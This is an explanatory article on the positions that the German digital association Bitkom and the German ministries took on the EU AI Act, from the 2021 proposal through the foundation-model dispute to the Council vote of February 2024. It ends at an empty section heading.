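# Bitkom and the German government on the EU AI Act

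## Bitkom, the German ministries and their first positions, 2021 to mid-2023

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in May 2024. Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, lobbied on the text throughout, while the German government helped negotiate it as the EU's most populous member state. Their positions were closest in autumn 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed in a joint non-paper that developers of large AI models should largely regulate themselves. A year earlier, Bitkom and the government had been much further apart and had disagreed outright on some provisions.

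Under the Act's risk-based approach, a company's duties depend on the danger of a particular use of AI, not on the technology itself. The Act bans a few uses. High-risk systems may go on sale only if they meet mandatory requirements and pass a conformity assessment, and systems with less risk face transparency duties at most. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside inspection before sale, or if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. Foundation models are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Companies build general-purpose AI systems, which are products with many possible uses, on such models. Both fit this scheme badly because they have no single use.

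A Commission proposal goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each agrees on its own version, and the two then negotiate a single text with the Commission in closed talks called the trilogue. That text goes to the member states' ambassadors, in a committee called Coreper, before Parliament and the ministers formally adopt it. For the AI Act, the Council agreed on its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and the trilogue began that same month.

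The Council decides on laws like the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote yes. Blocking a law takes at least four states that together have more than 35 percent of the population. Only yes votes count towards the majority, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so a law is harder to pass without its vote.

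German governments abstain fairly often in EU votes because the ministries with a stake in the matter must agree on a single instruction to the ambassador. When coalition partners run those ministries and cannot agree, Germany abstains. Diplomats in Brussels call this "the German vote". Germany nearly abstained on the AI Act in January 2024, when the ministries could not agree on the finished compromise, as Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported.

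### Whose voice Bitkom is

Bitkom reported having more than 2,200 member companies in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, its 27-page position paper for the trilogue, dated 13 July 2023. It counted among them 1,000 small and medium-sized firms, over 500 start-ups and "almost all global players". Of the members, 82 percent had their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU, 7 percent in the United States and 3 percent in other countries.

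Those percentages count companies without weighting them by size. About 150 of the 2,200 companies, or seven percent, are American, and if nearly all the global players belong, these presumably include the largest sellers of cloud services and AI models. So Bitkom represents both German companies that buy AI or build on it and the American companies that sell it to them. Both groups have an interest in fewer duties overall, but their interests conflict over who should carry the duties that remain.

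The July paper reflects the interests of both sides. In a list of overlaps with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Bitkom refers to "our AI-powered recommender systems and content moderation tools". An industry association has no such tools, and the phrase reads as though a platform company had supplied it. But Bitkom also insists that lawmakers must not push the burden onto the companies that deploy a foundation model, since they lack the data and know-how to meet the requirements. Bitkom usually reconciled the two by asking for cooperation along the value chain, in which the developer of a model hands over information and the company that puts it to a risky use is responsible for that use.

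### Who spoke for Germany

From December 2021 Germany had a coalition government of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP), known as the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. Three of its ministries dealt with the AI Act: the economy ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens), the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann (FDP) and the digital ministry under Volker Wissing (FDP).

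The conservative opposition criticised this arrangement in a parliamentary motion of 4 July 2023, CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). It complained that the justice and economy ministries formally shared the lead while the digital ministry was supposed to conduct the actual negotiations in Brussels, and cited the government's reply to an earlier question. That reply, Bundesregierung (2022), describes a narrower role for the digital ministry. The economy and justice ministries also led the negotiations in the EU's bodies, under a decree the chancellor had issued on 8 December 2021. The digital ministry took part in the coordination at home and presented the agreed German position when the telecommunications ministers met. Wissing therefore spoke for Germany when ministers voted, but Habeck's and Buschmann's officials had coordinated the position he presented, so his public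 remarks did not by themselves establish a German position.

The CDU/CSU-Fraktion also held that disagreement among the three governing parties had badly reduced Germany's weight in Brussels. This is a partisan judgement, from a motion signed by the opposition leader Friedrich Merz, but it has some support elsewhere. In December 2022 D16 (2022), the conference of the digital ministers of the German states, appealed to the federal government to negotiate with more commitment. Bundesregierung (2023), which answered a long questionnaire from the Left party in the summer of 2023, shows that the government was still undecided on several issues with the trilogue already under way. These included emotion recognition, whether developers should disclose copyrighted training data, and which listed systems might be exempt from the high-risk category. The government also gave the ongoing negotiations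 as a reason for saying little. It seems well supported that the coalition was slow to agree, but it is harder to establish whether this reduced Germany's influence.

On 15 November 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting the motion, with the votes of the coalition and the Left. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), the FDP members called many of the motion's points important but objected that it neglected civil rights.

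### A conditional yes in December 2022

Bitkom published a position on the Commission's proposal in August 2021. The outgoing German government, facing an election, submitted none and left the matter to its successor. The new coalition started from one passage in its coalition agreement, which the federal government was still quoting as its position in September 2022. In it, the coalition supported the AI Act and a risk-based approach, wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, and wanted to avoid "ex-ante" regulation that hinders innovation. Each of the three coalition parties could find its own priority in the passage. The aim of avoiding such regulation is hard to reconcile with support for the Act, because the core of the Act is an ex-ante requirement to check high-risk systems before they reach the market.

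Germany's ambassador agreed to the Council text in November 2022, though Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that the German government still hoped for adjustments. The Council's ministers adopted the text unanimously on 6 December. In an attached declaration, *Statement by Germany* (Council of the EU, 2022), Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and referred to its written comments of 8 November.

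Those comments matter more than the declaration because they show how Germany wanted to change the text. DGB (2023), a paper by the German trade union confederation, quotes them in favour of an opening clause, which would let member states pass stricter rules on AI at work to protect employees' "fundamental rights, health, and safety". On biometrics, the German government later confirmed that it had asked only that EU law not rule out identifying people after the fact, for instance when police evaluate evidence. Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023) had obtained a detailed German submission from October and reported that Germany repeated its points in November. Euractiv placed Germany much closer to the European Parliament than to the rest of the Council on AI at work, predictive policing, the classification of high-risk systems, and software that reads people's biometric features or emotions.

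Where the German government had reservations, it mostly wanted more protection, whereas Bitkom wanted less. On the day of the Council vote, Bitkom (2022) said the ministers had improved crucial parts of the draft but warned that focusing too much on risks would slow AI development in Europe.

Wissing had presented the German reservations at that meeting, but his public emphasis a month later was different. From January 2023 he warned repeatedly against building the AI Act mainly on bans and voiced concern about an AI-sceptical majority in Parliament. Even the CDU/CSU-Fraktion acknowledged this, though it called his intervention very late. His position was close to Bitkom's. When Parliament's committees voted on 11 May, Bitkom (2023) warned that bans and exaggerated requirements would drive AI development out of Europe, though it conceded that Parliament's draft was moving in the right direction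 on non-critical applications. Before the plenary vote on 14 June, its president, Achim Berg, used sharper language, saying in a statement by Bitkom (2023) that the law must not become a "KI-Verhinderungs-Act" (AI prevention act). Wissing spoke out before these two statements but after Bitkom's December warning, and this sequence gives no reason to think that either took the argument from the other.

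### Definition, high-risk list and general-purpose AI

Bitkom and the German government differed only modestly on the definition of AI. The Commission had included statistical methods and search techniques, which would have covered much ordinary software. The Council narrowed this to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply stored rules. Germany voted for that version. Bitkom welcomed the change but wanted a still narrower definition, and in July it asked lawmakers to concentrate on methods that learn from data. It preferred Parliament's wording, which followed the OECD's definition, because companies could then expect the same definition abroad. Its closest ally on this point was the opposition CDU/CSU-Fraktion, which argued in a motion that both the Council's and Parliament's versions were still too broad and that machine learning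 had to be the core. The motion appeared nine days before Bitkom's trilogue paper, but Bitkom was already asking for a narrow definition by then.

The high-risk list divided them far more. Under the Commission's proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council added an exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. In September 2022, while that text was still in draft, the government objected to a loosening of the classification, and the SPD's parliamentary group praised it for drawing a red line. The group's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022) called the change a back door for providers of risky applications. Bitkom wanted the classification loosened further. Berg argued in June 2023 that the risk-based approach would become absurd if almost half of all applications were classed as high-risk.

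By then Parliament had written its own filter, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm. Bitkom liked this even more than the Council's exception. But it opposed requiring companies that claimed the exemption to notify the authorities and wait up to three months for an objection, and proposed making notification voluntary. Germany had leaned toward Parliament on this question, but its position had since become unclear. When asked in August whether it supported sorting the listed systems this way, the federal government replied that it was still reviewing the matter.

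Bitkom and the German government disagreed most clearly over AI at work. Germany had asked for the opening clause, which would allow separate national rules, and Parliament included one in its text. Bitkom opposed it because such rules would undercut the single market and could slow innovation. It also objected to classifying all AI in recruitment and human resources as high-risk, because these tools might ease the shortage of skilled workers.

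Bitkom and the German government both wanted the AI Act to follow the EU's existing product-safety system, the one behind the CE mark. The government saw no reason to depart from that system's usual procedures for approval and market surveillance. But Bitkom wanted the Act to follow the system exclusively, while the government also sought rights for people affected by AI, which it acknowledged was a departure from classic product regulation. For medical devices, Bitkom went further and asked for the AI requirements to be included in the sector's own law.

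The two positions had the most room to converge on general-purpose AI. The Council had brought these systems into the Act but left the detail to later implementing acts by the Commission. Bitkom's *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), dated 14 December, rejected both decisions. It argued that regulating a system without a defined use undermined the risk-based approach, and that questions this important should not be left to the EU's administration. It still proposed amendments, under which the developer would become an "AI supplier" and could permit a customer to put the system to a high-risk use if the customer agreed in writing to take on the resulting obligations. This would presumably make it easier for large developers to pass those obligations on to small customers.

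After ChatGPT's release, Parliament added duties for foundation models themselves. Bitkom proposed deleting most of them: monitoring risks, mitigating bias, evaluating the model, reducing energy use and preventing illegal content. It argued that developers cannot foresee the countless applications others will build. It wanted to keep the requirements for technical documentation, instructions and a quality management system, so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion also accepted documentation duties, but only for very large developers. It wanted models below that threshold to face only the rules for systems that are not high-risk.

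In August 2023 the German government wrote that, as Bitkom also held, a foundation model should not count as high-risk because it lacks the concrete purpose on which the classification depends. It wrote that any requirements for generative AI had to be proportionate and workable along the value chain, and must not lead companies to put off developing such systems in Europe. Yet the government had voted for a Council text that regulated general-purpose AI systems, although Bitkom opposed such regulation in principle, and it still described that text as an answer to the risks of foundation models. It had not yet chosen between the Council's approach and Parliament's.

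## Foundation models in autumn 2023: where Bitkom and Berlin agreed most

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 added an Article 28b that placed duties on developers of foundation models, however the models were later used. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to register each model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In July, Bitkom asked for most of these duties to be removed. The German government was still undecided in late August, but less than three months later it had taken a position that Bitkom could endorse.

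### Bitkom's case against Article 28b

In an October 2023 position paper, Bitkom (2023) rejected Parliament's approach outright. It argued that risks arise from particular uses, which the developer of a foundation model does not know. Bitkom therefore expected that a developer required by law to assess these risks would do so less well than a company that knew the model's purpose.

In a footnote, Bitkom gave the example of two companies that could build on the same foundation model, one making a program that screens for skin cancer and the other a program that sorts job applications. The cancer program has to take skin colour into account, because it strongly affects the risk of the disease, while the hiring program must never do so. A developer who looks only at the model therefore cannot tell whether its sensitivity to skin colour will be necessary or discriminatory.

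This is a good argument against asking developers to remove bias without a particular use in mind, but it is weaker against the rest of Article 28b. A developer can test how easily outsiders can manipulate a model, or record what data went into it, without knowing how the model will be used. The German, French and Italian governments later assumed this too, since they wanted developers to publish information such as the results of bias studies and security tests.

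Bitkom wanted lawmakers to build on the Council's rules for general-purpose AI systems instead, because a system is a product and therefore closer to a concrete use. It made five proposals:

1. The definition should cover only a "directly usable AI application", so that nobody could stretch it to include models.
2. Each duty should fall on the company best able to control the risk, and providers should give deployers technical documentation and instructions.
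3. Providers who release a system under an open-source licence should face fewer requirements than commercial providers.
4. Copyright, energy consumption and data protection should stay out of these rules, because the AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Later legislation could fill any gaps.
5. Providers who exclude all high-risk uses in their instructions should be free of the provider duties, as the Council had proposed. A deployer who wanted such a use anyway could take over the duties by contract, and the provider would then have to supply the necessary information.

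Bitkom had already suggested the contract option in December 2022, but its stance on models had hardened since the summer. In July it still accepted some duties for model developers, such as documentation. In October it asked for documentation only from system providers and opposed any regulation of models.

### What the government had said by then

In the October paper, Bitkom also welcomed two "recent developments in the Council": a non-paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, and "the German government's statement". According to Bitkom, both would concentrate on general-purpose AI and remove foundation models from the Act.

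Bitkom gave neither a date nor a title for the German statement. The most likely match is a position that Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 2 October, under a headline that Berlin wanted two-tier regulation of all-purpose AI. Members of the Bundestag's digital committee discussed a German statement on the subject on 8 November, so one certainly existed, but only the date and the topic connect it with the Table.Media report. Germany's opposition in mid-November to two tiers for foundation models also counts against the match. Perhaps the government had wanted the tiers only for systems. Otherwise it changed its mind within six weeks.

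If the match is right, Germany had taken its position before Bitkom publicly appealed to it in October. On 9 October, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz and President Emmanuel Macron met for a summit, Bitkom's new president, Ralf Wintergerst, called on Germany and France to secure the best possible conditions for AI developers in the trilogue. In Bitkom's *AI Act* (2023), he warned that separate rules for foundation models would put their development and use in Europe seriously in doubt. Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, also wrote to the EU's lawmakers that month.

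The economy ministry set out the government's view on 25 October in the Bundesregierung's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, a reply to questions from the far-right AfD. It wrote that regulation should start primarily with the application, because the risks materialise only there, and that requirements for general-purpose AI had to be foreseeable, proportionate and achievable. When the AfD asked whether Article 28b dealt appropriately with the risks of generative AI, the ministry referred back to this general answer and did not expressly reject the article.

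Bitkom's October paper gave the same reason in nearly the same words. The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because the idea that risk depends on use underlies the whole Act, and the government had already used it in August to reject a blanket high-risk label for generative AI.

### From the October trilogue to the joint non-paper

At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. On 5 November, Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft that would require every developer to document what its model could and could not do and to show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess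 systemic risks and meet auditing obligations.

On 9 November, members of the Council's working group on telecommunications openly opposed this plan, above all Germany, France and Italy. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Euractiv reported the next day that the entire law was at risk, as its later article *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* recalled.

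Support for the German position appears to have extended beyond the FDP, whose politician Volker Wissing had earlier warned about overregulation. On 8 November, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the digital committee debated a motion by the Left party to class all foundation models as high-risk. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP said that this would drive their development out of Europe. He thanked the government, and Anna Christmann in particular, for addressing the issue in the German statement. Christmann was a Green politician and the commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups in Robert Habeck's economy ministry. Tabea Rößner, also a Green, rejected the blanket high-risk label too and asked for a flexible solution, though she supported her party's colleagues in the European Parliament on sustainability and copyright.

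The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) records how officials explained the joint non-paper's origin on 13 December. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economy ministry, said the initiative began when the three countries' economy ministers met in Rome. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry insisted that no single ministry had written the paper and the government as a whole had agreed on it. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU complained that the digital ministry had played no part in the AI Act talks. Wissing disagreed, saying he had personally proposed a code of conduct for AI developers to his G7 colleagues. Brantner's and Wissing's accounts could both be true, since the joint initiative came from the economy ministers but much of its content came from the G7 code.

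### How mandatory self-regulation was to work

Italy, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments accepted regulation of general-purpose AI systems. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime.

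The mandatory part was the model card, a document describing a model to people who want to build on it. Developers would have to write one for each foundation model and make it available. As examples of current practice, the governments listed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training, whose number roughly indicates its size), the intended use and its limits, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. Best practice among developers would determine the details.

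The codes of conduct could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the draft Act's article on such codes. An "AI governance body" could check how developers applied the model cards and help write guidelines. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority was to make any suspected violation public.

The governments wanted to start with an observation period without sanctions, but did not say how long it should last. A sanction system could follow if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches, though only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

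Suppose a developer left the results of its bias studies off a model card. A firm that had built hiring software on the model could report this, and the authority would publish the suspected breach. If the developer still did nothing, it might lose customers, but it could be fined only after the observation period, further uncorrected breaches and the impact assessment, and presumably only after new legislation. The sanctions would also cover only transparency, so a developer that accurately documented a serious flaw in its model could not be sanctioned for the flaw.

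The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened the duties. It too included model cards. Talks on 27 November still made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 5 December, the day before the decisive trilogue, Bitkom publicly backed the three governments. Wintergerst called their proposal "the better way forward" in Bitkom's *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023). He repeated Bitkom's argument about unforeseeable uses and added that rigid rules would soon be obsolete.

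Wintergerst stressed that binding self-regulation would still involve rules. Companies, researchers, associations and civil society would work them out together, and they could include requirements for technical documentation and safety standards. But he did not mention the governance body, the publication of suspected breaches or the possibility of later sanctions, the parts of the proposal that would have put pressure on developers.

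Bitkom wanted to keep models out of the law, and it supported self-regulation as a way to do so only after the governments had proposed it. It had not asked for codes of conduct in its October paper, its summit statement or its letter with Numeum.

After the trilogue produced a deal with two tiers of duties for models, Brandl told the digital committee that little of the non-paper seemed to have survived. Brantner replied that the paper had made a very noticeable difference. She also said the government had never wanted to keep models out of the regulation, only to let codes of practice govern the smaller ones. She has a point, because a mandatory model card would have needed some legal basis. However, the non-paper did not distinguish between smaller and larger models, and Bitkom had understood the earlier German statement as a plan to remove foundation models from the Act.

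### Where the positions differed

Bitkom and the government agreed that the law should regulate applications and that companies building on a model need information from its developer. They agreed less on what that information should include.

Bitkom wanted no copyright provisions in the Act. In its answer of 25 October, the government welcomed transparency about training data in principle, as long as it was reasonable, technically feasible and compatible with security and legitimate secrecy. Christmann came closer to Bitkom's position on 8 November. She described copyright as a matter for separate regulation and pointed to the 2026 review of the EU's copyright directive, though she still saw a need for transparency. The SPD went further than the ministry. Its committee member Parsa Marvi wanted the Act itself to protect copyright and to make developers disclose their use of protected works.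 The non-paper did not list training data among its examples of what a model card should contain.

Bitkom also wanted energy use left out. Marvi, a coalition politician, said that, as far as his party knew, the government was pressing in the trilogue for more transparency on energy consumption and greenhouse gas emissions. His account is second-hand, and he gave it while explaining why the Left's motion was unnecessary. The government didn't mention energy in its October answer or in the non-paper, so if it did press for this, it was not a priority in the dispute over foundation models.

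The difference over tiers is less clear. Bitkom and Numeum's letter *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotations* (2023) supported a risk-based approach with "only higher-risk models in scope". This seems to accept special rules for some models, whereas the three governments opposed a two-tier approach and wanted a model card for every model. But the associations also rejected requirements for foundation models as such and recommended regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, so by "higher-risk models" they may have meant models in high-risk products rather than especially powerful ones. If so, the governments were asking for slightly more than Bitkom, because even a developer whose model served only harmless purposes would have had to publish a card.

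Bitkom and the government disagreed more plainly on open source. Bitkom wanted lighter duties for open-source providers, but Brantner told the committee in December that the government was critical of the exemption in the deal.

### The claim that industry lobbying produced the German position

Taylor Wessing wrote that Germany, France and Italy had made a sudden U-turn "under pressure from national AI companies", and named the German developer Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral. Jascha Bareis made the same claim in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) and added that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were also trying to weaken the rules. Neither account identifies a meeting, letter or official through which this pressure reached the German government. Bareis cites figures on lobbying in Brussels, where technology companies spent over €97 million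 a year and industry lobbyists held 192 of 271 meetings with the Commission on two other digital laws. These figures show that the industry had excellent access to the EU institutions, but they are weak evidence about decisions in Berlin.

The companies had a clear interest in the outcome. Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, and Aleph Alpha had recently received funding commitments of $500 million. On the day of the October trilogue, Aleph Alpha joined two other AI companies and an association in a statement on the Spanish proposal, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Large American companies also stood to gain. Taylor Wessing noted that the stricter tier would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe.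 The three governments would have spared these providers by opposing the tier, although the governments justified their approach with the hope that European players could emerge.

It is unclear from the dates who influenced whom. In July, before the government had a position, Bitkom publicly proposed deleting most of the duties for foundation models, but its October paper came after the German statement it welcomed. Other interventions came too late to explain the German government's shift. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators against two-tier regulation. But both governments had already opposed the tiers by then, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, published before a meeting on 14 November. DOT Europe's *AI Act*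 (2023), a joint criticism by associations representing European and international IT companies, appeared nine days after the non-paper.

The economy ministry also heard from opponents of the technology companies. On 24 October, eleven organisations from publishing, music, film, broadcasting and football asked it to support and tighten Parliament's copyright provision, in SPIO's *Stellungnahme zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023). The next day the ministry sent the Bundestag an answer that welcomed transparency about training data. The letter is unlikely to have produced a government position overnight, and similar caution should apply before attributing a position to Bitkom's influence because it resembles Bitkom's own.

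France may have influenced the German government's position more than any German association did. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on 4 December, described France as the firmest opponent of tough rules, with Germany and Italy supporting it. If so, Mistral's influence in Paris could have affected Berlin indirectly. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the German government had its own statement by early October.

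Critics also objected to the substance. AI experts warned the German government in a letter of 28 November that dropping foundation models would be seen as "a historic failure". Bareis argued that the codes would be lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions, and that the costs of compliance and liability would shift to public agencies and thousands of smaller companies. He overstated the first point, since the governments had proposed a body that could check the model cards and had left room for later sanctions. But they committed to neither, so the objection is fair for at least the first years. Meyer-Cabri replied on 13 December that Germany had always supported the Act and had wanted self-regulation only for models, because that field was changing especially fast.

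Many German companies shared the worry about costs. DIHK (2023), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, considered the risk duties Parliament proposed disproportionate and the two-tier plan immature. But it wrote on 15 November that the G7 code should not replace transparency requirements for foundation models, and that companies needed binding rules.

The German AI Association has more than 400 members and, like Bitkom, represents both developers of foundation models and companies that build on them. In its statement of 30 November (German AI Association, 2023), it agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications. It opposed tiers based on the computing power behind a model and wanted no new copyright obligations. But it asked for a defined list of minimum requirements for a defined set of developers.

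Its reason was that a small company using a poorly documented model for a high-risk purpose takes on a liability it cannot manage. Such a company might then turn to the largest developers, which can afford to protect their customers against legal claims. Weak duties for developers could therefore entrench the companies that already dominate the market. In July and October, Bitkom had also defended companies that deploy models, but by December it was content to leave their protection to self-regulation.

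## From the December deal to the vote of 2 February 2024

The trilogue ended late on 8 December 2023, after about 37 hours of talks. The deal divided general-purpose AI models, the Act's new name for foundation models, into two tiers. All developers would have transparency duties, and developers of especially powerful models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers to society at large. The negotiators set the threshold for the upper tier at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in the economy ministry, told the digital committee of the Bundestag on 13 December that, as far as the ministry had heard, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above it.

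More details emerged when the text leaked in January. *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a requirement that developers publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists penalties for general-purpose AI among the text's provisions. Developers could follow codes of practice, which they would help to write, until European standards were ready.

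Germany, France and Italy got the codes and transparency duties their joint non-paper had asked for, but the deal also included the two tiers they had opposed and the sanctions they had wanted to leave out at first. The codes, which in the non-paper had largely replaced legal duties, now described how to comply with them.

### How Bitkom and the ministries judged the deal

The next morning, Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the result a "politischer Schaufenster-Erfolg", a political showcase success, at the expense of business and society (Bitkom, 2023). He objected that the EU would regulate general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their use. He approved of codes of practice but said they covered only a small part of the duties, while the law rigidly fixed the rest. He feared that nobody would be able to adapt these rules to new technology.

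Four days later, Brantner told the committee nearly the opposite. She said that foundation models would face only transparency duties, at first through codes of practice and later through standards, and that this was "exactly the proposal we made". She admitted that the ministry had feared a worse outcome in the weeks before.

Brantner's description fits the lower tier but leaves out the extra duties for the most powerful models. Bitkom was right that the law itself contained the main duties, but its fear of rigidity was exaggerated. Brantner expected that the EU could update the threshold between the tiers without another trilogue and consider other criteria, such as the number of users. Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), a law firm's summary, confirms that the Commission could place a model in the upper tier even if its training stayed below the threshold.

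The two lead ministries also considered parts of the Act other than the rules for models. Brantner welcomed the exemption for research and development and the provision for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under supervision. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry spoke mainly about biometric identification. Germany had wanted a complete ban on real-time identification in public spaces but had found no majority for it in the Council. The deal banned the practice in principle but allowed exceptions for serious crimes, with a judge's approval. Meyer-Cabri considered this very close to the German position. Thomas Jarzombek of the opposition CDU/CSU called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed biometric surveillance and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy.

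Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, appeared before the committee later that afternoon and declined to give a verdict until he had seen the written text. He repeated that the law should regulate applications where possible, not the technology. This was also Bitkom's main complaint, but Wissing had been making the argument since before the deal. He added that he did not want people to assume he meant to reject the compromise.

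Wissing also denied that the division of responsibilities caused any friction in the government. He said the ministries always found common positions very quickly and had a shared idea of what a good result would be. This may have been true at the time. Meyer-Cabri told the committee that the whole government would have to check the text against that standard once it arrived, and when the ministries did so, they disagreed.

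### The coalition dispute in January

On 12 January, Table.Media reported that the FDP's members of the European Parliament opposed the deal, above all because of biometric recognition in public spaces. Their negotiator, Svenja Hahn, accused the Spanish Council presidency of producing a text that departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points. Bitkom did not mention biometric recognition in December or in its statements on the vote, so it shared only the FDP's economic criticism.

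Mangin reported in *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act* that several governments complained in mid-January about inconsistencies in the text. France and Germany also wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their own AI companies. It is unclear which German ministry pushed for this. The economy ministry had sounded content in December, so the digital ministry seems more likely.

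The governments received the final text on Sunday, 21 January, less than two weeks before their ambassadors were due to vote on 2 February. On Monday the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi published an 892-page version, which set the deal beside the earlier positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament, shared a more readable version of 258 pages.

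Kirsten Rulf, who had worked on the Act for the German Chancellery, told the trade publication Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight", especially for countries like Germany, where ministers run their departments independently. A Council official told Tech Monitor that governments had an exceptionally long time compared with earlier laws.

On 24 January, Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, presented the text to national officials. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that most governments kept their reservations because they had not had time to study it fully. When Belgium officially circulated the final compromise on 26 January, Germany still had no position.

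By 29 January the Chancellery had intervened. According to Table.Media, the SPD and the Greens supported the deal, while the FDP, and Wissing's ministry in particular, resisted it. It is unclear what the Chancellery did, but the resistance ended the next day. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024) reported, citing four sources, that the FDP had dropped its objections. Wissing then announced that the wrangling had ended "with an acceptable compromise". Bertuzzi described him as isolated among the coalition partners.

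The justice ministry's position is harder to establish, because its minister, Marco Buschmann, also belonged to the FDP. In December, Meyer-Cabri provisionally welcomed much of the deal. Between 22 and 29 January, the ministry seems to have made no public statement on the vote. According to Table.Media, it joined the economy ministry on 30 January in announcing that Germany would vote yes. On the day of the vote, Buschmann spoke of "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe", according to an economy ministry release (BMWK 2024).

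All this suggests that Wissing did not have Buschmann's full support, and that the dispute was partly between two FDP ministries. But Buschmann may have had private doubts, especially about biometric surveillance, so it would go too far to say that his ministry backed the deal throughout.

### Could Germany, France and Italy have blocked the Act?

Other governments watched Berlin because France was looking for allies to block the Act or at least win concessions. By the figures the Council of the EU uses for its votes, Germany had 18.72 percent of the EU's population, France 15.11 percent and Italy 13.25 percent. The three countries together had 47.08 percent, which left the other 24 states with 52.92 percent, less than the 65 percent that a law requires.

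Even so, the three could not have stopped the Act alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union* reproduces the wording of the EU treaty, under which the majority counts as reached if there are fewer than four opponents, however many people they represent. This prevents a few large states from blocking laws on their own.

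Any fourth state that did not vote yes would have been enough, even the smallest. Austria was the obvious candidate. According to Pinsent Masons, which relied on reporting by Politico, it was inclined to favour weaker rules for models, as Italy was. Slovakia also had reservations, though it mainly wanted clearer terms and international alignment. Austria and Slovakia together have only about 3 percent of the EU's population, but with German participation this did not matter:

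| States not voting yes | Share of EU population | Could they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | No, a fourth state is missing |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | about 49% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria, Slovakia | about 37% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | about 32% | No, they need more than 35% |

France could therefore have blocked the deal without Italy but not without Germany, unless it had won over a larger state that had shown no sign of opposing the deal. This is why Bertuzzi wrote that Germany's decision tipped the balance decisively against France.

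Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Tech Monitor that France and Germany were unlikely to form a blocking minority, since Germany would use up a lot of political capital and look destructive. EU officials saw "no chance" of the text failing, according to Sidley. The officials had an interest in sounding confident, but Hacker's argument is persuasive. Two of the three coalition parties wanted the Act, so the realistic danger was that Germany would abstain by default because the coalition could not agree.

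On 2 February all 27 ambassadors approved the text. Austria and Slovakia recorded their concerns in statements, and France agreed "with strict conditions" on how the EU should apply the law.

### What Wissing gained

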